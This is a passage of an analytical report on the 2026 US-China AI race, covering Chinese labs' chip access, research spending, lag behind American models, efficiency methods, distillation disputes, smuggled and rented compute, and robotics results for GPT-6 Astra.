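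Horinger's figures support the argument up to a point. Over 90 days at 40% of peak speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is half the training compute of Grok 4 and more than that of most 2026 Claude models. Utilisation on Huawei's chips may well be lower, but even at 20% the total would be above 10²⁶. There are signs that Chinese companies are trying to do this. Hart cites a report that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

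But Horinger probably serves many customers, who would lose access if one developer used the whole site for three months. The largest training runs are also growing, and at the same speed, GPT-6 Astra's would occupy Horinger for almost 11 months. CSIS itself expects a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips to fail in the long run, since a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030.

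For now, China can probably find the chips for a large final training run, but it is much harder for a Chinese laboratory to do so and still have enough chips for experiments and customers.

### What a laboratory can afford

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined. Anthropic's spending has since risen, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends in 31 hours what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, although Anthropic's figure also covers serving its customers.

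The table breaks down research spending using Denain and Wu's figures. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
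| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 18 times as much as Z.ai. On everything else, which is mostly experiments, it spent 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai.

Experiments use a lot of compute because a developer cannot tell in advance which changes will work. If a laboratory tests 100 changes to its training method, each with 1% of the compute of the final run, the tests together use as much compute as the run itself. Smaller tests use less compute but can mislead, because some improvements only show their value in large models. Epoch AI points out that the transformer is one such improvement. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute has to test fewer ideas or test them at a scale where it may overlook the best ones.

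A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found little evidence for it. MiniMax devotes a larger share to final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding the final run of MiniMax's video generator would lower its share to about 12%, or somewhat more if that model's experiments were excluded too.

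MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, included here because they published their accounts before selling shares. Alibaba and ByteDance can spend far more, so the gap between the richest Chinese developers and the leading American ones is probably narrower than the gap in these figures.

### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model on its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

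The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The estimates differed because they were based on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the model handles new work.

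More recent evidence points to a shorter lag. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, took 93 days to match an American model on the Progress Index. If an earlier American model had already passed that level, the true lag is longer. On a separate index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points below the top closed models.

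The lag also varies by skill, and a large gap in one skill can evidently close within a single release. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than recent American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Three months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81% on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

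Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* seems to contradict all of this, because it puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, gave a similar figure of about 3% in October. Stanford's percentage compares ratings from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those of chess players:

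share of votes for the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference in ratings ÷ 400))

The top ratings were around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model 56% of the time. Epoch AI notes that voters also preferred GPT-5 to its cheaper version, GPT-5-mini, about 56% of the time, even though the smaller model does considerably worse on some tests. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well. The percentage itself means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%, but the votes would be the same.

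A 2.7% gap in these ratings is therefore compatible with a lag of seven or eight months. The Arena figure is useful for judging how a chatbot will seem to an ordinary user, but the lag is a better guide to how well it will handle difficult work.

### What seven months means

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its tasks, most of them in software, double about every 3.6 months. A lag can then be turned into a ratio:

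ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

| Lag | Where it comes from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | Smallest gap since 2023 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | Average since 2023 | 3.8 |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 4.7 |
| 9 months | Press projection, November 2026 | 5.7 |
| 14 months | Largest gap since 2023 | 15 |

A seven-month lag means that American models can handle tasks about four times as long as Chinese models can. The best public models METR has measured can handle 27-hour tasks, which is most of a working week, so the best Chinese model would manage tasks of about seven hours, or one working day.

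The calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the same curve as American ones, only later, and that a lag measured across many subjects holds for METR's software tasks. Since Chinese models do worse on some private programming tests than on public ones, the real ratio in software could be higher. The ratio also depends heavily on the pace of progress. If time horizons doubled every seven months, the same lag would give a ratio of only two.

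The nine-month projection dates from late November, after the United States restricted rented chips and moved against smuggling and distillation. It appears in both Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Parekh, who puts the earlier lead at three to six months. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai had already said the gap might be widening.

### Other explanations for the lag

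Chips may not be the only constraint. Chinese companies also have less money, pay researchers less and may be pursuing different goals. Electricity is not a constraint. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap.

Lower spending explains some of China's disadvantage. China plans to invest $532 billion in computing infrastructure over five years, according to Hart, or about $106 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and American companies account for most of it. China would probably have fewer chips than the United States even without export controls. But in September 2026 Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip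 rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). When chip supply already falls short of demand, extra spending mainly raises prices.

The effect of talent is harder to separate from that of compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI also notes that companies with plenty of compute produced most of the best-known advances, including the transformer and reasoning models. Researchers may move to these companies partly because they can run larger experiments there. If so, the shortage of chips contributes to the shortage of talent. China's strength in vision is evidence against a general lack of skilled researchers, since the same universities and companies lead the world in that field, which needs few chips.

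China's AI industry also divides its chips among many companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American leaders with dozens of Chinese developers and sees having so many developers as a strength. Blablová and Rahman see it as a weakness for frontier training, because each developer gets only a fraction of the supply. The government could direct more chips to one company, and CSIS expects it to. But if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use, they may have little reason to do so.

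All these explanations probably account for part of the lag, but the chip shortage makes each of the others harder to fix. Even so, the lag is surprisingly short. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the same training scale about 17 months later. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so their developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

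## How far efficiency and distillation make up for scarce computing power

Chinese developers stretch their computing power by designing models that need less of it and by training on the answers of stronger American models. They also add to it with smuggled and rented chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI proposed a test for methods that save compute. Such a method closes the gap only if it helps laboratories with little compute more than those with a lot:

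remaining gap = compute gap × leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain

Suppose an American laboratory has ten times the compute of a Chinese one. If the Chinese laboratory learns to train three times as efficiently, the effective gap falls to about 3.3 times. Once the American laboratory adopts the same method, the gap returns to ten times. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance but also raises the level that developers with the most compute can reach.

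### Mixture of experts

An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. The developer divides many of the model's layers into small blocks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores every expert, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. The layer then adds up their results. The router learns during training which experts to use. The developer has to spread tokens evenly among the experts, or most tokens may go to a few experts while the rest learn little.

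Google researchers built a large model of this kind in 2017, but DeepSeek did much to popularise the method. The table's figures for the 2025 models come from *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), and the rest come from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active for each token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
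| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

Only the parameters active for each token count towards training compute. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so at six FLOP per active parameter per token, the main phase of training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 3,100 H100s could do that in 90 days, compared with about 100,000 if every parameter had processed every token. This comparison overstates the saving, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would probably be more capable.

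A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use, since the router may select any expert at any moment. DeepSeek stores most of V4's parameters in a 4-bit format, but V4-Pro still fills the high-bandwidth memory of at least ten H100s, which is a serious limitation for a country short of such memory.

### Compressed attention memory

Language models also need memory for the text they are working on. For each token, the model stores a key and a value in the key-value cache. The key helps it find relevant passages later, and the value holds the information to retrieve. To write the next token, the model compares a query with all the stored keys and blends the values whose keys match best, a step called attention. The cache and the computation per new token both grow with the length of the text, so an agent that has read a million tokens of code and error messages runs slowly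 and uses a lot of memory.

DeepSeek has reduced this burden in stages. Its V2 model of 2024 introduced latent attention, which stores a shorter list of numbers in place of the full keys and values. V3.2 added sparse attention, in which a small component ranks the stored entries and the model reads only the most relevant. V4 combines two methods. Some layers merge the entries for every four tokens into one and read only the best matches, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains. Other layers compress the entries much more heavily and read them all.

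DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The same amount of cache memory could therefore handle ten times as many conversations of that length. Hugging Face puts the cache at about 2% of what an established design would need. The smaller cache helps much less with short questions, where the parameters take up most of the memory.

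### Why rivals can copy these methods

DeepSeek publishes its designs and its models' parameters, so competitors can adopt both. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture of experts with latent attention "similar to DeepSeek-V3". DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that Moonshot had already used for Kimi K2. The developers of vLLM, free software for running language models, added support for V4's attention design and published an explanation of it.

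South Korean companies use similar methods. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters whose sparse attention uses only 2,048 earlier positions for each new token. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that another design cuts memory use and computation to about a quarter. American companies can read the same papers, and OpenAI has published its own mixture-of-experts model.

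Chinese companies may still have an advantage in finding methods that save compute. A laboratory short of chips has a strong incentive to try risky ideas, while a company with a huge training run loses more if one fails. But Epoch AI doubts that this outweighs richer laboratories' ability to run more experiments. Those laboratories can also keep their discoveries secret, whereas DeepSeek publishes its own.

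Followers can also copy a leader's methods within months. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Its version used about half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But even a follower that learns a new method on the day of its release still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving.

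On Epoch AI's test, efficient design and distillation do little to close the gap between Chinese and American models, because they greatly improve both.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In the original method, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. A teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 4%, and these probabilities contain more information than the word "Canberra" alone. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they train the student on the teacher's answers instead.

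A project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how little text distillation can require. In 2024 its researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

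Distillation meets Epoch AI's test better than the other methods do. The developer of the teacher model has already paid for the failed experiments and long training runs, and the student's developer gets some of the benefit by paying for the teacher's answers. The leading company has no stronger outside model to learn from. It can distil its own models into cheaper ones, but that does not advance the frontier.

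In January 2025 DeepSeek published an experiment in which it trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on 800,000 examples, or about four billion tokens, with its reasoning model R1 as the teacher. Epoch AI compares the results on three tests: AIME, a difficult mathematics competition; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
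|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored three percentage points below the teacher on MATH and more than nine below it on GPQA. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but its 33.8% on GPQA is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On GPQA, the largest student kept 80% of the teacher's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%.

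### Why the savings are uneven

Distillation saves the most compute when the developer wants a narrow ability. Epoch AI estimates that it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only severalfold for GPQA. A small model can learn a procedure for solving equations, but GPQA's questions across biology, physics and chemistry also require many facts, which take up parameters. The smallest student model did badly on AIME, which is as narrow as MATH but harder, so a narrow skill takes little compute to transfer only up to a certain level of difficulty.

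For broad ability, the evidence is weaker and the savings look smaller. Olmo 3, which was trained partly by distillation, beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though other improvements may account for part of that. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, but they often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the model it learned from could keep the same broad abilities.

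A developer with few chips therefore gains most by distilling a few valuable skills, such as programming. The resulting general-purpose model is strong where its developer bought good examples and weaker elsewhere. This may help explain why the lag depends so much on the test. Before Kimi K3, the forum post *How far behind are open models?* put open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. That difference would follow if developers distilled answers to questions like those in the public tests.

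Distillation's low cost also suits specialised work. The Chinese government encourages distillation because it makes AI cheaper to use in manufacturing, AsiaOne reports. Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A factory or an army that needs one skill may not mind if a distilled model has become worse at unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

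### The dispute over distillation

American security agencies think distillation explains most of China's progress. In an advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' work. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It alleges that they used resellers to hide their identity and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

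China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run *Global Times* that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Distillation is common and need not involve a rival's model. For example, DeepSeek built V4 by training separate models for mathematics, programming and other areas, then distilling them into one. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. A US official told Reuters that, in talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

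The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some details in the advisory make its strongest claim doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after the original V3 and R1, so they could only have helped with later updates. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures that place Fable 5's public release at about 9 June. Moonshot launched K3 38 days later, on 17 July. That was enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to train one with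 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch.

The amount of text involved also suggests that distillation plays its role late in training. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through at least ten million exchanges, which Epoch AI converts to about 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, but only 0.3% of the text it used to train V4-Pro. A small amount of excellent data can greatly improve a model's reasoning, but the developer still has to pay for the main training run and probably also needs large-scale reinforcement learning.

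Recent delays are better evidence that distillation matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. If Chinese developers could easily do without answers from American models, better safeguards should not have delayed a flagship model. However, the claim comes from one anonymous source familiar with the matter, and Z.ai has an obvious reason to blame someone else for the delay.

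### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling and renting chips add computing power directly, but they help only the side that cannot buy chips freely. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of those chips were about as fast as an H100, their combined computing power would exceed Horinger's.

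Renting has probably supplied more computing power. The *South China Morning Post* figure of one million H100-equivalents for 2026 is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Rented chips also come with Nvidia's software and fast connections, which makes them more useful for training than Huawei hardware with the same nominal computing power. Alibaba reportedly used Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, at a data centre that another company operated for it.

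The November rule on remote access now threatens Chinese companies' supply of overseas compute. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that compute entirely, according to people who spoke to Reuters. A slowdown that large implies that chips are still more than a minor concern for Moonshot, despite its efficient designs. By late November, data centres in Asia were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reported.

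### Moonshot's models as a test

Moonshot combines all these methods. Its Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Training compute at the frontier typically grows about fivefold a year, so this efficiency gain alone would not have let Moonshot keep pace. It would also have needed more chips or better data.

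Raschka measures how long each open-weight model took to match the best American closed models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. He counts from the day a closed model first reached a given score to the day the open model's parameters became public. K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. Customers could use K3.1 Pro online from 23 October, 52 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The often-quoted figure of 93 days is the gap as of 3 December, and it grows each day until a better open model appears.

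Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. It cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5. By early December it had lost that position, with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 368 on the index that Raschka uses and K3.1 Pro at 337.

Having plenty of compute does not guarantee a better model either. Amazon, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. It scored 323 and was 175 days behind, almost three times as long as K3.1 Pro's lag.

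Moonshot had more trouble serving its customers. Three days after launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the model's parameters offers a way round this, because companies with more chips can then run K3 themselves. This helps K3 spread but gives Moonshot no extra chips for training its next model.

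### Whether the gap closes

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in compute several times over but does not close it. The lags since then allow a rough check. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, a follower's lag depends on the gap that remains after its extra savings:

lag in months = 12 × ln(remaining gap) ÷ ln 5

| Follower's extra saving | Remaining gap | Lag |
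|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17 months |
| 2 times | 5 | 12 months |
| 4 times | 2.5 | 7 months |
| 7.5 times | 1.3 | 2 months |
| 10 times | 1 | None |

The average lag of seven months since 2023 corresponds to a fourfold saving, which fits Epoch AI's judgement well. K3.1 Pro's lag of about two months would require a 7.5-fold saving, more than Epoch AI expected in April. However, Moonshot's compute may be more than a tenth of the leaders', and the index may favour the skills that Moonshot worked on most. One release is also not enough to establish a trend.

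Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about what happens after that. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn that judgement, particularly if a laboratory with few chips found it first and kept it secret. A change in the supply of chips could also overturn it, through better Chinese production, looser export controls or more successful smuggling.

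Other developments could widen the gap in capability between American and Chinese models. American companies could reserve their strongest models for selected customers, which would leave Chinese developers with weaker models to distill from. Companies with the most compute can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. If that becomes a large advantage, the gap in capability could grow even if the gap in chips stays the same.

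## Whether strength in one field carries over to another

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier partly by using chips sparingly and by learning from American models. China's strength in computer vision and its huge manufacturing industry might also help, but both could lose value if general-purpose systems take over the work that specialised ones do now.

### Three Chinese races

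Chan, who told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to use, expanded on this in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* in March 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, much of it to pursue artificial general intelligence. Chan argues that Chinese companies are competing in efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into machines and everyday devices.

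Success in one of these races can help in another. Chinese developers have worked hard on quantisation, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. A 4-bit parameter takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, so a quantised model may run on fewer scarce chips and also fit in a phone or a car. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone with an assistant that can operate apps by itself, though it has had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps. Giving models away also helps adoption. Airbnb's customer service, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

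Manufacturing strength also carries over between physical products. Electric cars, drones and robots all need batteries, motors, cameras and cheap electronics, and Chan credits these overlapping industries with much of China's advantage in physical AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that Chinese robot makers can revise a design and put it into production quickly because their suppliers are nearby. China also controls much of the supply of magnets and batteries, so it could slow robot makers elsewhere. But Rhodium Group thinks China needs foreign customers to profit from this capacity, and other governments may restrict Chinese connected devices on security grounds.

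None of these advantages produces the advanced chips needed to train a frontier system. Selling robots and cars brings in money and data, but Chinese companies would still have to use them to build better general-purpose models with limited compute.

### Robots, driverless cars and AI users

The table compares the two countries on three kinds of machine. The factory figures come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, the humanoid figures are estimates by the research firm Omdia, and the taxi figures come from the companies themselves.

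| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Humanoid robots shipped, 2025 | AgiBot over 5,000, Unitree about 4,200 | Tesla and Figure about 150 each |
| Driverless taxi rides per week | Baidu 250,000 (October 2025) | Waymo over 400,000 (February 2026) |

China has five times as many factory robots as the United States but about four times as many people, so it has only about a quarter more robots per person. Many factory robots also repeat fixed movements without any AI, so the count is a better measure of manufacturing than of AI.

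China's lead in humanoid robots is much larger, at least in units shipped. But researchers and universities bought many of the robots, so shipments do not measure how much useful work they do. In driverless taxis, the largest American service was ahead of the largest Chinese one. The national totals may be closer than this comparison suggests, because WeRide and Pony.ai also run large Chinese fleets.

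It is harder to tell which country uses AI more, because CSIS compares three surveys with contradictory results. In a July 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, although slightly more American organisations had fully implemented it. In March 2025 McKinsey found almost no difference, with usage at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese.

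The surveys may all be accurate, because the first two counted organisations and Microsoft counted people. Microsoft's figures show a lower rate of use in China than in the United States, but they imply that China has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million. Chan may be right that China prioritises adoption, but these surveys do not show that it has done better at it than the United States.

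### How general-purpose models learned to see

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers. To make it accept images, developers usually pass each picture through a vision model like ViT, which produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text. Developers then train the combined system on pictures with captions, questions and answers. Some developers instead train on text and images together from the start.

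The combined model can relate images to what it has learned from text. For example, it can assess whether a ladder in a picture is standing safely, although nobody trained it to answer that question.

In 2025, general-purpose models were still far behind specialist models on the specialists' own tasks. Ramachandran and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on standard vision tasks. It named the main object in about 77% of ImageNet pictures, against 91% for a leading specialist. It had more trouble locating objects precisely. For this test, they repeatedly cut each picture into a grid and asked GPT-4o which parts contained the object. It scored about 61 out of 100 when its boxes had to overlap the correct ones by at least half, against 91 for a specialist detector. When the required overlap rose to three-quarters, GPT-4o's score fell to about 32 and the specialist's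 only to 86.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models interpret images better. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) replaced the pictures given to models with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had trouble interpreting the pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, so they were getting information from the pictures that the descriptions left out.

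General-purpose models will be harder to match to specialised detectors on speed and cost than on accuracy. A compact detector needs about 10 billion FLOP per picture. If a picture takes up 1,000 tokens, a general-purpose model with 450 billion active parameters needs about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read it, or 90,000 times as much. At a quarter of an H100's peak speed and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs 0.15 to 0.3 cents per picture. Checking ten pictures a second from one camera would therefore cost $1,300 to $2,600 a day. A smaller general-purpose model would cost much less, but still far more than a detector on a chip inside the camera.

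General-purpose models will therefore probably take over occasional questions about pictures before continuous monitoring. They can also improve specialized models. A developer can pay once to have a large model label 100,000 pictures and then train a small detector on the labels.

### SenseTime's change of business

SenseTime, one of China's leading face recognition companies, had to respond to this shift. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, as its business with Chinese cities shrank. In April 2023, less than a month after GPT-4 came out, it launched the language model SenseChat. Epoch AI estimates that SenseChat took 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as the largest image-recognition model had taken but less than a fifth of GPT-4's total.

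The company already had some of what it needed, including researchers who could train large neural networks and a big data centre that it had opened in Shanghai in January 2022. Generative AI grew from 35% of its revenue in 2023 to 64% in 2024. So a vision company could move into general-purpose AI commercially, even while on the US Entity List.

But SenseTime did not become one of China's frontier leaders. DeepSeek and Moonshot overtook it without any background in surveillance cameras or face recognition. People and methods from computer vision may have carried over better than SenseTime's market position did. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, is a former SenseTime vice-president, and language models now also use ResNet's method of training deep networks. Face databases and police contracts are much less useful for teaching a model to write code. One company's history is limited evidence,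 but it suggests that a lead in vision gives a country skilled people rather than a lead in general-purpose systems.

### The case that frontier models could leap ahead in robotics

Robotics is a harder case than vision because a robot has to act as well as see. Many robot controllers contain a small vision-language model, which processes the instruction and the camera images, and a separate part that produces the movements. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses an open model with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. In Helix, the vision-language model runs slowly and passes guidance to a faster network that sends commands 200 times a second.

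Anyone can download models of this size, so a company does not need a frontier system to build a robot controller. Partly for that reason, the Foundation for American Innovation concluded in August 2026 that robotics was only weakly tied to progress at the frontier. It judged such models good enough for the language side of robotics.

The think tank's article also argued that this could change abruptly once frontier models pass some level of capability. They might become good enough to control robots themselves or to direct specialised controllers. They might also help researchers build realistic simulations, work out robot movements from ordinary video, or find better training methods. Any of these could reduce the need to collect data by steering robots by hand, and forecasts based on the slow growth of such data would then underestimate progress.

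The article also gives reasons for doubt. Robots may need more real-world data, however capable the model is. Coding agents had not yet sped up robotics dramatically, which might be a sign of that need. Specialised controllers might also become very good before frontier models have much effect.

### What happened after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than three weeks after the article appeared. Until then, general-purpose models had been poor at controlling robots directly. In July, Berman and colleagues reported that such models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, when steering a simulated arm from camera images.

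*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. At every step, the model received three camera views and the positions of the arms, then chose where each hand should go next. Ordinary software without learned skills turned that choice into joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts and ranked above all 40 specialised controllers on the public leaderboard. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% and DeepSeek's Flash model in 1.9%.

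A jump from 0.9% to 22.5% between models from one company is the kind of break the Foundation for American Innovation had described. Results by task type are more mixed. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best specialised controller.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
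| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
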